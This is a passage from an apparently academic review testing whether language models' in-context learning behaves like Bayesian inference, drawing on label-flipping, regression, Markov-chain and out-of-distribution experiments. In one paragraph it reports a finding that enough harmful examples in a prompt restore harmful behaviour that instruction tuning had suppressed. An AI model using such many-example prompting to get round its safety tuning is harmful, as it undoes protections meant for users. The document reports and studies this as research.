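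The results of Kossen and colleagues are a further test of the two-task model, because the choice of a million to one did not depend on them. Wrong labels outnumber right ones by at least ten in 18% of prompts with 100 random labels, a larger share than with 16, so the two-task model implies that random labels do more damage in longer prompts, as Kossen and colleagues found. But it also implies that random labels seldom make a language model less certain, and that enough reversed labels make the language model as certain of the reversed rule as it ever was of the ordinary one. Their results contradict both predictions.

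Adding a third task, in which the labels are unrelated to the reviews, fixes the first failure. If this task has a prior probability of 1/100 and half the labels are wrong, the predicted probability of the right label falls from 0.8 to 0.72 after 16 labels and to 0.52 after 32, but the most probable label stays the same. Explaining the gap for reversed labels requires another change, such as assuming that reversed labelling is less consistent than ordinary labelling.

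Each of these repairs is reasonable, but the modeller has now chosen the prior odds, the reliability of ordinary labels, the reliability of reversed labels, and a third task and its prior to explain four qualitative findings. This is the overfitting that worries Hitchcock and Sober. The model also still doesn't account for scale.

### No examples and hundreds of examples

A zero-shot prompt contains the question but no examples, and it sometimes works better than a few-shot prompt. OpenAI's original results for GPT-3 on LAMBADA were 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Min and colleagues mention that, under the channel method, a 13-billion-parameter model did significantly better with no examples than with correctly labelled ones.

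The Bayesian explanation is that unnatural joins between examples mislead the inference. This is less ad hoc than it may look, because Xie and colleagues needed a noise term for their proof anyway. But nobody knows how large the noise and the signal are in web text. Depending on those sizes, examples could either help from the start or hurt at first and then help, so the theory would have allowed the opposite result too.

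By contrast, when Riechers and colleagues' transformers got worse over the first few coin flips, the three biases and their equal priors had already determined how large the effect should be, so nothing could be adjusted to fit the result.

Results with larger numbers of examples also differ. Min and colleagues found that scores hardly rose beyond eight examples. Kossen and colleagues found that the probability of the right label kept improving after accuracy had levelled off. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds or thousands of examples and reported large further gains on many tasks. A Bayesian can say that scores level off when the posterior has concentrated on one task, and keep rising when the model has yet to distinguish between similar tasks. Both explanations could well be true, but unless someone specifies how similar the tasks are, the Bayesian account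 is compatible with either result.

The DeepMind researchers also tried reversed labels, and with enough examples accuracy approached the level for ordinary labels. This is better evidence for the Bayesian account than the general gains are. A Bayesian who gives reversed labelling any probability above zero must eventually adopt it if the examples keep following it, whereas Kossen and colleagues had judged from the plateau that more examples were unlikely to close the gap. The two experiments used different models and measures, so the disagreement isn't settled.

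### The defence from unification

The defenders' best reply is that the account unifies these findings and shows experimenters which parts of a prompt to vary. If every part of a prompt is evidence about the task, damaging any part could hurt performance, even when the labels are already random.

Min and colleagues' other experiments broadly fit this. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from a news corpus lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most cases. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points under the direct method, but by at most 2 under the channel method, where the model doesn't have to produce a label. When the labels or the inputs were removed, so that the prompt no longer consisted of pairs, models performed about as poorly as they did with no examples, or worse.

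MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 with extra training on few-shot prompts, was an exception. Random labels lowered its score by less than one point, and under the direct method its score barely depended on the example inputs either. This is surprising, because such training might be expected to make a model use more of the evidence. A Bayesian can answer that the format alone was enough to identify tasks in MetaICL's training data. That may be true, but it is another explanation given after the result was known.

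The account may deserve little credit for suggesting the experiments. Min and colleagues cite Xie and colleagues' theory among earlier work, but they introduce the inputs, labels, format and pairing only as possible sources of signal. The Stanford AI Lab post connected the experiments to Bayesian inference after the results were known. Someone with no theory might have tried changing the same parts.

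The Bayesian account does unify these findings, but so far only by describing them in a shared vocabulary. As with the adjustable priors in psychology, it would be more useful if values estimated from one finding also predicted another. For instance, the two-task model with prior odds of a million to one implies that answers switch once 21 of 32 labels are wrong. Lu and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels, so a modeller could estimate a prior from part of their curve and test whether it predicts the rest.

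## Predictions that separate the Bayesian account from its rivals

A successful prediction favours the Bayesian account over a rival only if the rival predicts something else. Three common rivals are that a network runs gradient descent on the examples in its prompt, that it copies whatever followed the same token earlier, and that it averages the examples' answers, with more weight on examples similar to the query. Each of these is a procedure, so it could be an alternative to Bayesian inference or the way a network carries it out.

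### Three rival accounts

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, repeatedly changes the parameters by a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed that a transformer does something similar while it reads a prompt, by training a small model that exists only in its activations. They showed that a single attention layer can carry out one step on a regression problem if it lacks the softmax, which normally turns attention scores into weights that add up to one. When they trained such a layer on regressions with ten inputs, its predictions matched one step of gradient descent almost perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* distinguishes learning an optimizer, such as gradient descent, from learning an estimator, such as ridge regression. A learned optimizer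 is a rival to the Bayesian account only if it stops at a different estimate from the Bayesian one.

Induction heads are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever came next. Catherine Olsson and colleagues linked their formation to a sharp change in in-context learning during training. Feder and Urbanke note that the evidence for this link is causal in small attention-only transformers and correlational in larger ones. A head that simply repeated the earlier continuation would compete with the Bayesian account, because it would be certain after one case. But later researchers found heads that count continuations, which is compatible with Bayesian inference, so the two accounts then disagree only about how strongly to copy. For example, if there are 64 possible tokens and every distribution over what follows A is equally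 likely beforehand, a Bayesian who has seen B follow A once gives B a probability of 2/65, or about 3%, the next time.

Similarity-weighted averaging predicts the answer for a new input from the answers to similar inputs. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) compared a simple version, which averages the answers of the three nearest examples, with a 16-layer transformer trained on noiseless regressions with eight inputs. The transformer's predictions were much closer to those of ordinary least squares (squared difference below 0.01) than to the nearest-neighbour average. An average can't fall outside the range of the example answers. If the only example has an input of 1 and a target of 0.5, averaging predicts 0.5 for every new input, while a line through the origin with a positive slope predicts a negative value for an input of −1.

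If the weights don't have to add up to one, the similarity account is harder to refute, because ridge regression's prediction is also a weighted sum of the targets, with weights that depend on the inputs. The similarity and gradient accounts also overlap. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify in context by kernel gradient descent. One step of kernel gradient descent on squared error, starting from a prediction of zero, gives a sum of the targets weighted by similarity.

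### Where gradient descent and Bayes agree

With a Gaussian prior on the weights and Gaussian noise, ridge regression gives the Bayesian estimate, and gradient descent can reach the same estimate. Suppose there is one weight with a standard normal prior, the noise variance is 1, and the prompt has one example with input 1 and target 0.5. Ridge regression estimates the weight as 0.25. Gradient descent on the same penalised error, starting at zero with a learning rate of 0.25, gives 0.125 after one step, 0.188 after two and 0.219 after three, and approaches 0.25.

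Stopping early can give a different answer. In this example, a single step with a learning rate of 0.5 happens to give 0.25. With an input of 2 and a target of 1, the same step gives 1, while the Bayesian estimate is 0.4.

Akyürek and colleagues found that a network's depth affects which procedure it resembles. On noiseless data, where the Bayesian answer is the least-squares solution with the smallest weights, transformers with eight or more layers matched that solution. Those with two to four layers were closer to ridge regression, with a penalty that is unnecessary for noiseless data. One-layer transformers were closest to a single gradient step, though still not very close. So the gradient account describes the outputs of very shallow networks better than the Bayesian account does.

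Using larger networks, Akyürek and colleagues varied the noise and the spread of the true weights. In every condition, the ridge penalty that best fitted the transformer equaled the Bayesian value, which is the noise variance divided by the prior variance of the weights. This is a quantitative success for the Bayesian account, but a gradient learner could match this result by adjusting its learning rate and number of steps. Von Oswald and colleagues found that training tunes the learning rate to reduce the average loss. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that transformers can approximate ridge regression as closely as desired. Linear regression with a Gaussian prior is therefore a poor test for distinguishing the two accounts.

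### A weight of +1 or −1

A different prior separates them. Suppose the weight is either +1 or −1, with equal probability, and the noise variance is still 1. This prior has the same mean and variance as the standard normal, so ridge regression with the same penalty gives the same estimates as before. The Bayesian estimate changes. An example with input x and target y multiplies the odds in favour of +1 by e^(2xy), and the posterior mean after several examples is

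$$\hat{w}_{\text{Bayes}} = \tanh\Big(\sum_i x_i y_i\Big), \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{1 + \sum_i x_i^2}$$

For one example with an input of 1, the estimates are:

| Target | Bayesian estimate | Ridge regression | Whichever of +1 and −1 fits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 1.5 | 1 |

A target of 3 is strong evidence for +1, so the Bayesian estimate is almost exactly 1. Ridge regression overshoots to 1.5, a weight that the prior rules out.

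An experimenter who compared only average errors on very short prompts could easily miss the difference, which is obvious when the target is 3. After one example with an input of 1, the expected squared error in the weight is 0.45 for the Bayesian and 0.50 for ridge regression. After four such examples, the errors are 0.07 and 0.20.

Panwar and colleagues studied a version of this problem, using regressions in which the first weight was always 3 or −3. Their transformers closely matched the posterior mean at every prompt length. No fixed number of ordinary gradient steps on squared error, starting from zero, could have produced this match, because the resulting estimate is always a linear function of the targets and the posterior mean for this prior isn't linear.

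*Transformers as Statisticians* shows that a transformer can run several statistical procedures on a prompt and select the one that best predicts held-out examples. In the example with a target of 0.5, selecting the better-fitting weight gives an estimate of 1, while averaging gives 0.46. Panwar and colleagues argue that their transformers didn't need a separate selection step, because a posterior average moves towards the right family as evidence accumulates. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) also reports that trained transformers approximated the Bayesian answer for mixtures of regression tasks, though this became harder with more dimensions and more mixture components.

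The gradient account could still correctly describe the steps the network takes. The first gradient step from zero computes the sum of the x_i y_i, which is everything the Bayesian formula needs, and a later layer could apply the tanh to produce the Bayesian estimate.

Von Oswald and colleagues' general hypothesis is also broader than gradient descent on squared error, because it refers to an "implicit" loss that the network constructs from the prompt. If theorists can choose that loss freely, they can fit the hypothesis to almost any forecast, just as they can describe any coherent predictor as Bayesian by choosing a suitable prior. They therefore have to specify both the loss and the prior before a result can favour either account.

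### Sources with known Bayesian predictions

In experiments from October 2026, Feder and Urbanke fully specified the Bayesian prediction. They drew new parameters for every training sequence, so a network could learn only the family of sources and the prior. Their reference, "informed Bayes", is the posterior predictive for that family and prior.

Their sources include the coins and the hidden pairs described earlier. All except the coins are Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next token depend on the current token.

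| Source | What all sequences share | What each sequence has to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | The prior over biases | The bias |
| Known pairs | Which pair each of the 64 tokens stands for | How each member of the pair changes |
| Hidden pairs | That each of the 16 tokens stands for a pair | Which pair each token stands for, and how the members change |
| Uniform base | That no token is generally favoured | The probabilities after each of the 64 tokens |
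| Shared base | That the same tokens tend to be common after every token | Which tokens those are, and the probabilities after each token |
| Pooled | That the sequence comes from one of the three 64-token families | The family and its parameters |

The 64-token sources also have a depth setting. To produce the probabilities after a given token, the process draws as many random probability vectors as the depth, multiplies them entry by entry and rescales the result. At depth zero, every token has the same probability (or its base probability, in the shared-base source). Larger depths concentrate the probability on a few tokens.

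The Bayesian calculation can be much harder than the network's. For the hidden pairs, informed Bayes sums over 259,459,200 ways of assigning tokens to pairs. For the shared-base source, the Bayesian calculation has no simple formula at most prompt lengths, so Feder and Urbanke estimated the result by sampling and checked the numerical error.

They also used the Bayesian loss curve to predict how many tokens a transformer would need to reach a given accuracy on the known pairs. They chose three accuracy targets and saved the Bayesian forecasts before evaluating the transformer on new sequences, so nobody could adjust the prior after seeing the transformer's results. In six of 12 comparisons, the transformer reached the target at the same tested length as the Bayesian predictor. In the other six, it needed the next tested length, which was about 20% more tokens.

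### Four tests on changed or unfamiliar conditions

We expect a close match on the training distribution because of the log-loss identity. Feder and Urbanke therefore ran four more tests, two on sequences outside the training family and two on particular situations inside it. They didn't retrain the network or change the Bayesian prior.

| Test | Quantity, in bits per token | Prediction | Transformer |
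|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong factorization | Regret after 1,024 tokens | 2.237 in the limit | 2.309 |
| Mid-sequence change | Extra regret from two changes | 0.345, twice that from one | 0.350 |
| Unseen context | Saving over a uniform forecast | 0.799 | 0.793 |
| Onset of copying | Saving from using token order | 0.262 | 0.263 |

In the wrong-factorization test, they took a network trained on known pairs and randomly swapped the labels of the 64 tokens. The members of each apparent pair then no longer changed independently, but informed Bayes gives no probability to anything except two independent chains. If F and S are the first and second members of the current apparent pair, and F′ and S′ are those of the next one, the regret of informed Bayes settles at

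$$H(F' \mid F) + H(S' \mid S) - H(F', S' \mid F, S)$$

where H is the average remaining uncertainty in bits. This is the information that two separate chains can't use, and no amount of further text removes the loss. At a depth of four it averages 2.237 bits. Informed Bayes hadn't quite reached this limit after 1,024 tokens, when its regret was 2.299 bits, so the transformer's 2.309 was closer to the Bayesian forecast than the comparison with the limit suggests.

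A non-Bayesian predictor could reach the same limit, for example by counting how each member of the pair changes, smoothing the counts slightly and multiplying the two forecasts. The limit therefore tests whether the network still treats tokens as pairs, but provides little evidence about its prior. It is evidence against a predictor that learns what follows each of the 64 labels, because that predictor's regret would eventually fall to zero. The comparison before the limit is more demanding, and the networks did less well there. After 32 tokens, the two-layer network's regret was 0.209 bits higher than that of informed Bayes, though a four-layer network reduced the gap to 0.062 bits.

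In the mid-sequence change, one or both members of the pair get new transition probabilities after 256 tokens. Log loss adds up across independent parts, so two changes should add exactly twice as much to the loss of informed Bayes as one change does. After 1,024 tokens, one change had raised the transformer's loss by 0.173 bits. Doubling the unrounded figure gives the prediction of 0.345 bits for two changes, and the measured increase was 0.350. The theory supplied only the factor of two, since the 0.173 was measured on the transformer.

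Feder and Urbanke acknowledge that any predictor that treats the two members separately and symmetrically would show this doubling. The speed of recovery is more distinctive. Informed Bayes assumes that the source never changes, so it keeps giving full weight to tokens from before the change. A predictor that gradually forgot old tokens would also show the doubling but recover sooner. After two changes, the total regret was 0.416 bits for the transformer and 0.417 for informed Bayes, so the transformer recovered as slowly as informed Bayes.

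The unseen-context test covers cases where the current token appears for the first time, so an induction head has nothing to copy. In the shared-base source, informed Bayes can still use what followed other tokens. At a depth of one, after 64 tokens, informed Bayes saved 0.799 bits over a uniform forecast and the transformer saved 0.793. In the uniform-base source, other tokens carry no useful information, and the transformer's forecast was almost exactly uniform.

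A simple rival does well on part of this test. It forecasts from how often each token has appeared so far, which amounts to averaging over all earlier contexts equally. At small depths it was close to informed Bayes. At a depth of eight, after 64 tokens, its loss was 0.211 bits above the Bayesian loss, compared with 0.012 bits for the transformer. It also did badly on the uniform-base source, where its loss at a depth of one was 0.337 bits above that of the uniform forecast. To pass both halves of the test, a non-Bayesian predictor would have to use the counts in some cases and ignore them in others.

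The copying test measures when using the order of the tokens becomes worthwhile. Feder and Urbanke trained one transformer on normal shared-base sequences and another on shuffled ones, which preserve how often each token appears but remove information about which tokens follow which. The difference in their losses measures how much the network gains from order. The Bayesian counterpart is the difference in loss between informed Bayes and a Bayesian predictor that uses only token frequencies. At a depth of three, after 64 tokens, the two differences were 0.263 and 0.262 bits, each with a standard error of about 0.03.

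At a depth of zero, order carries no information, and looking for a pattern in it made both kinds of forecast slightly worse. A predictor that added a fixed bonus for earlier continuations, tuned during training, could also do worse at a depth of zero and better at a depth of three. The size of the change is therefore better evidence than its direction, but the sizes didn't always match. After 32 tokens at a depth of zero, looking for order made informed Bayes worse by 0.031 bits and the transformers worse by 0.067 and 0.061 bits in two training runs.

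Another coin experiment gave a larger discrepancy. Feder and Urbanke tested the network trained on biases of 0.2 and 0.8 on sequences whose bias switched from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 flips. A hundred flips after the switch, a typical sequence still leaves a Bayesian with odds of about 13 billion to one in favour of the wrong coin. The transformer adapted better, with a loss 0.174 bits lower than the Bayesian loss at that point. In the same kind of test, the network trained on every bias stayed within 0.009 bits of its own Bayesian reference. So a network can match informed Bayes almost perfectly on its training distribution and still update differently when the evidence favours one coin this strongly.

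Together, the tests are good evidence that these networks learned the structure of their sources and, in most conditions, how much weight to give the evidence. They are weaker evidence against gradient descent, because none compares the networks with a gradient-based predictor. They also cover only synthetic sources with at most 64 tokens and networks with at most 26 million parameters. Some results come from a single training run, and the shared-base tests all use the same setting for how unequal the common and rare tokens are.

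### Predictions for language models

Feder and Urbanke suggest that the same tests apply to language models. On text from outside its training family, a model's predictions should stay worse than they could be, however long the prompt is. The model should also adapt to a change of source as slowly as a Bayesian who expects no change. But nobody has specified the family for web text. Real documents change topic and quote other documents, so a Bayesian who had learned from them would expect some changes and might adapt quickly. Without a stated prior, either fast or slow adaptation could count as a success for the Bayesian account.

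Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a prediction that needs less information. It gives the probability of the right answer after n examples:

$$p(n) = \frac{\rho_+\,P_+^{\,Kn+1} + \rho_-\,P_-^{\,Kn+1}}{\rho_+\,P_+^{\,Kn} + \rho_-\,P_-^{\,Kn}}$$

P₊ is the probability of an example's answer under the right task, and P₋ is its probability under the other tasks. The ρ terms are the priors of the right task and the others, and K is the "efficiency" with which the model uses examples. The derivation treats all the examples as identical. If P₊ is 0.8, P₋ is 0.2, the right task's prior is 0.1 and K is 1, the probability of the right answer is 0.26 with no examples. It rises to 0.38 with one example, 0.58 with two, 0.73 with three and 0.78 with four.

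They first tested the formula on small transformers trained on GINC, the artificial dataset of Xie and colleagues. The rivals were a power law, a power law that levels off at both ends, and a logistic curve in the logarithm of n. Averaged over five model sizes, the prediction errors as a fraction of the average probability were:

| Share of the curve used for fitting | Bayesian | Power law | Bounded power law | Logistic in log n |
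|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 5% | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.114 | 0.081 |
| First 10% | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.057 | 0.061 |
| First 20% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| First 50% | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| All of it | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.027 |

The first four rows show the error on the held-out part of the curve. The Bayesian formula predicts best when fitted to the first 5% of the curve, but the power law is slightly better at 10%. With more data, the four formulas perform almost equally well. The Bayesian formula's advantage at 5% could mean that the Bayesian assumptions are right, or only that this formula is less likely to go wrong when fitted to few points.

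The results for language models trained on text are no more decisive. Arora and colleagues fitted the four curves to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, on reasoning questions, personality tests and harmful requests. The average errors were 0.163 for the Bayesian formula, 0.168 for the power law, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.160 for the logistic curve. Most of the differences weren't statistically significant. Because non-Bayesian curves fit equally well, Arora and colleagues don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners.

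The algebra suggests why a good fit says so little. The formula can be rewritten as

$$p(n) = P_- + (P_+ - P_-)\,\sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{\rho_+}{\rho_-} + Kn\,\ln\frac{P_+}{P_-}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

which is an ordinary S-shaped curve in n. P₋ sets its floor, P₊ its ceiling, the prior its midpoint and K its steepness. Any curve that rises in this shape between two probabilities fits for some choice of the four, whatever process produced it. With K fixed at 1, the floor and ceiling would determine the steepness. In the example above, every new example would have to multiply the odds in favour of the right task by exactly 4. Letting K vary gives up that prediction. Fitting several tasks together restores only a little of it, because they then share one value of K.

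The fitted values of K also make a literal Bayesian reading difficult. Arora and colleagues introduced K because an example can contain several tokens and some examples are more informative than others. But for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, K ranged from 1.54 on a set of logic questions to 0.026 on a test of narcissism. Taken literally, a K of 0.026 means that the model needed about 39 examples to update as much as the formula would after one example if K were 1.

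The best argument for the formula is that its parameters are interpretable, whereas a power law has no parameter for the prior over concepts. On GINC, where the five concepts were equally likely, the fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, and K generally rose with the length of the examples.

The interpretation is less secure for language models. Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Tuning lowered the prior of harmful behaviour, but enough examples in the prompt still brought the behaviour back. They conclude that tuning changes only the prior over tasks, not the model's knowledge of each task. Their own estimates don't fit this well, because other parameters also changed for harmful requests. The fitted ceiling P₊ fell from 0.85 to 0.39, and K more than doubled.

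A better test would apply the fitted parameters to a kind of prompt that wasn't used to fit them. Suppose two tasks are equally easy to recognise, and a prompt contains ten examples of one and then ten of the other. Under the Bayesian formula, the evidence cancels and the model's forecast should be the same as with no examples. A power law in the number of examples doesn't cover such a prompt. If the model followed the more recent examples, that would refute the formula, which ignores order, but a Bayesian account in which the task can change partway through could still predict it.

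## Prompts that pretraining made improbable or impossible

Ordinary text seldom gives ten examples of one task followed by ten of another, and low pretraining loss guarantees little about how a model handles such prompts. Bayes' rule usually gives an answer for strange prompts as well as familiar ones, but training may have done nothing to make the model follow the rule on strange ones. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that the theorem of Xie and colleagues tolerates some mismatch between prompts and pretraining text but doesn't cover arbitrary prompts in natural language. How much the Bayesian account can predict about an unusual prompt depends on why the prompt is improbable.

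### Three grades of improbability

Some prompts are rare in training but come from a task in the mixture. Suppose one training sequence in a million comes from a coin that lands heads 95% of the time, and the rest come from the two coins with biases of 2/3 and 1/3. After 95 heads in 100 flips, the odds in favour of the rare coin are about 60,000 to 1, so a Bayesian identifies it easily.

Other prompts are possible under the mixture but not typical of any of its tasks. For example, both common coins can produce 50 heads in 100 flips, but they very rarely do. When the flips come from a fair coin, the mixture is misspecified, but the posterior is still defined.

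A prompt can also have probability zero under the pretraining distribution, for example if it shows a coin landing on its edge when no coin in training could do that. Bayes' rule then multiplies every prior probability by zero and divides by a total of zero, so the posterior is undefined. The log-loss identity implies that training does not constrain the model's forecast after such a prompt.

Of the other two cases, only one becomes rarer as prompts get longer. Sequences from the rare coin have a total probability of one in a million at any length, but the probability of a sequence with exactly half heads falls from about 0.0002 at 100 flips to about 7 × 10⁻²⁸ at 1,000, so no training run would ever contain one of the longer balanced sequences. Even at 100 flips, pretraining only weakly constrains what the model predicts after a balanced sequence. A model that forecast heads with probability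 0.99 after every such sequence would be 2.3 bits from the posterior predictive, but this would add only 0.0005 bits to its average loss on the next flip.

The main difficulty with a known task is usually that the examples fit several tasks. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* describes a test in which Qwen3 models had to name the sport associated with a country. The 30-billion-parameter model was right 56% of the time when given eight examples of distinctive national sports, but only 16% of the time when the eight examples also fitted other rules. Almost any account of in-context learning would predict a difference in this direction, so prompts from known tasks do little to test the Bayesian account.

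### Flips of a fair coin

*A Research Question* asks what a model trained on the two common coins will do with a sequence that is half heads. If d is the number of heads minus the number of tails, the posterior odds in favour of the heads-heavy coin are 2 to the power of d, and the Bayesian forecast of heads is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(1 + \frac{2^d}{1 + 2^d}\right)$$

The forecast equals 1/2 when d is 0, 0.6 when d is 2, and 0.647 when d is 4. With a fair coin, d moves up and down at random, and its typical size grows with the square root of the number of flips. After 100 flips, d is at least 4 or at most −4 in 76% of sequences. The forecast therefore swings between about 1/3 and about 2/3, and is near 1/2 less and less often.

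When the coin is fair, a forecast of either 1/3 or 2/3 has an expected log loss 0.085 bits per flip higher than a forecast of 1/2. The Bayesian's average excess loss is 0.066 bits on the flip after the first 100 and 0.079 bits on the flip after the first 1,000. The forecasts get worse with more evidence because the Bayesian becomes more confident in one of the two wrong values.

The posterior never settles here, because the coins are equally far from the truth. According to the note, it will contract to the coin closest to the truth, but that happens only if one coin is closer. If the test coin landed heads 51% of the time, the posterior would favor the heads-heavy coin in about 98% of sequences after 10,000 flips.

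*Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (Müller, Hollmann and Hutter, 2024) works through a case without a tie, where the prior has coins with biases of 0.3 and 0.6 and the flips are again fair. The average forecast is close to 1/2 after a few flips, but then moves towards 0.6, the bias closer to 1/2. The paper describes such Bayesian models as becoming "exponentially worse". The confidence in the wrong coin does grow exponentially, but the excess loss levels off at 0.029 bits per flip.

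A trained network need not make this mistake, because training hardly distinguishes the Bayesian from forecasters who avoid it. Consider someone who forecasts the observed frequency of heads, but never goes below 1/3 or above 2/3. After 1,000 flips, the average losses on the next flip, compared with someone who knows the coin's bias, are:

| Forecaster | Coin from training | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|
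| Bayesian with the two-coin prior | Less than 0.0001 bits | 0.079 bits |
| Observed frequency, kept between 1/3 and 2/3 | 0.0004 bits | 0.0007 bits |

A slight inductive bias in the architecture or training algorithm could easily outweigh a difference of 0.0004 bits, and some architectures have a relevant one. Attention takes weighted averages, and the average of ten identical items is the same as the average of a hundred. Müller and colleagues trained a transformer without position information on coins with many different probabilities of heads, then gave it sequences of only heads. Its predicted probability of heads stayed the same however many heads they added, although the posterior predictive probability should have risen. A network like this can compute the frequency of heads much more easily than d.

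Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) ran small-scale experiments in *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* and found that transformers are less prone than Bayesian inference to collapse onto a single component of the mixture. They note that this may help when no component is right.

Other evidence is mixed. Feder and Urbanke's network stayed close to the Bayesian forecast in the wrong-factorization test, even though the sequences came from outside its training family. But their two-coin network recovered from a change of coin faster than the Bayesian predictor did, which is consistent with less collapse. Whether transformers follow Bayes' rule on prompts that fit no task seems to depend on the case, and the pretraining mixture alone isn't enough to predict when they will.

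### Averages that look like new tasks

Müller and colleagues defend the Bayesian explanation by arguing that a model can produce forecasts unlike any task in its training data and still follow the posterior. They built priors from finite lists of functions so that they could compute the exact posterior predictive, trained transformers on examples drawn from those functions, and compared the transformers' predictions with the posterior predictive on unfamiliar data.

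In one experiment, every training function was a step, flat on both sides of a single jump. When the prompt contained points along a smooth slope, the transformer predicted a smooth slope. The exact posterior did too, because many steps were compatible with the points and their average was smooth.

In another experiment, every training function was a sine wave of the same frequency, shifted left or right. When the test points came from a wave of a different frequency, no shift fitted them well, and both the posterior and the transformer predicted an almost flat line.

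A transformer trained on a mixture of straight lines and level sine waves learned to predict a sine wave that slopes gently upward, although its training data contained none. Earlier work by Steve Yadlowsky and colleagues had suggested that transformers could not combine two families of functions this way. The posterior predictive does combine them, because it is a weighted average of waves and lines.

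These results are good evidence for the Bayesian account, because the transformers mostly matched the posterior's specific and rather surprising predictions for prompts that were typical of no training task. The results also undermine the common argument that a model must have gone beyond Bayesian inference if its output resembles nothing it was trained on.

The experiments also show where averaging stops helping. A function that steps up and later steps down could be an equal average of two single-step functions. But each of those functions fits part of the data very badly, so the exact posterior gives both little weight, even with more data, and its prediction is much too flat.

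As Müller and colleagues made the test data less probable, their network stopped following even this flat forecast and instead copied the nearest examples. It stopped matching the posterior well before the probability reached zero, although in principle it should match wherever the data have positive probability. A training set that contains no sequences of a certain kind has the same effect on a network whether those sequences were impossible or very rare.

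The network and the exact posterior eventually disagreed on the uphill waves too. Given more points from such a wave, the posterior moved away from its good early forecast and settled on a wrong function, as it does with the coins, while the network kept predicting an uphill wave. Müller and colleagues call this an erroneous approximation. It is one if the target is the posterior, but the network's prediction had the right shape. They rule out unfamiliar length as the cause because they had trained the network on prompts of up to 100 examples. Ujváry and colleagues report the same kind of resistance to collapse, but Müller and colleagues found it in a paper that defends the Bayesian interpretation.

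### Where the posterior is undefined

Müller and colleagues give a simple demonstration of what can happen when a prompt has probability zero. They trained 100 small networks to output 0 for an input of 0 and 1 for an input of 1, with no other inputs. The networks all learned this, but for inputs between 0 and 1 they disagreed, depending on the random seed. After the researchers added a little noise to the training inputs, so that values in between could occur, the networks became much more consistent. (These were plain feed-forward networks, not transformers learning in context.)

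A model's behaviour on such prompts need not be arbitrary. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a transformer on strings that consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. These strings obey two rules: the letters occur equally often, and no a follows a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so no string in the training distribution begins with it. Its likelihood is zero under every possible string length, so the posterior over lengths is undefined (0/0). But a model can still respect the first rule, for example by adding two b's.

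The transformer balanced the letters in 43.7% of its completions of such prompts, averaged over 20 training runs, while an untrained network never did. Reizinger and colleagues then trained two more models, one with an extra objective that encouraged balancing and one with an extra objective that discouraged it. All three trained models reached the same minimal test loss but differed greatly in how often they balanced the letters. The loss therefore can't explain the 43.7%, and the researchers attribute it to inductive biases, meaning the preferences built into the architecture and the training process.

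They also prove that in-context learning can fail on prompts that are improbable but possible. If in-context learning works for a mixture of hidden Markov models, then for any tolerance, however small, and any sufficiently long prompt, some distribution within that tolerance of the mixture gives the wrong answer the highest probability. The proof swaps the probabilities of the two most likely answers after prompts of that length. These prompts are so improbable that the swap barely changes the distribution as a whole.

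The theorem shows that a model can have a low loss and still fail, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce such a model. It also uses a different distribution for each prompt length, so it doesn't construct a single model that fails at every length. To behave like one of these distributions, a network would have to learn a very specific exception, which ordinary training seems unlikely to teach it.

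The most direct challenge to the Bayesian account is Ujváry and colleagues' second finding, that transformers can generalize compositionally even when the posterior is undefined. They conclude that such rational-looking behaviour can't be "any form of generalized Bayesian inference using only the training data". *Transcending Bayesian Inference* reports the same kind of generalization and hypothesizes that transformers learn general algorithms rather than only fitting the training mixture.

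The posterior over training tasks can't fully explain what a model does with a prompt, since in these cases there is no such posterior. The finding doesn't rule out Bayesian inference on the training distribution, where the log-loss identity still applies. It is also qualified by the words "using only the training data", so a Bayesian could still take the prior from somewhere else.

### Unsupported instructions and unsupported tasks

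*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* distinguishes two ways a prompt can fall outside the support. Either the task was in the pretraining mixture but never appeared with this instruction, or the task was missing from the mixture.

Its example of an unsupported instruction is "revert", which can mean "reply" in Indian English. A model might know perfectly well how to draft replies, but have met "revert" only in code, where it means "undo". Leaving aside the query, the posterior odds after some examples are

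$$\frac{P(\text{undo} \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{reply} \mid \text{prompt})} = \frac{\pi(\text{undo})}{\pi(\text{reply})} \times \frac{P(\text{"revert"} \mid \text{undo})}{P(\text{"revert"} \mid \text{reply})} \times \prod_{n} \frac{P(\text{example}_n \mid \text{undo})}{P(\text{example}_n \mid \text{reply})}$$

If "revert" has probability zero under the reply task, the middle fraction is infinite. A strict Bayesian then permanently rules out the reply task, as long as the examples are possible under the undo task. If the examples are impossible under both tasks, the posterior is undefined.

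The theorem replaces the infinite fraction with a finite one. It starts from an instruction that did occur with the right task and moves in a straight line, through the space of vectors that represent tokens, to the new instruction. A transformer's operations are smooth enough to extend the fraction along this line and give a finite value at the end. The error in the model's answer after N examples is then at most

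$$\beta e^{-\alpha N} + \varepsilon$$

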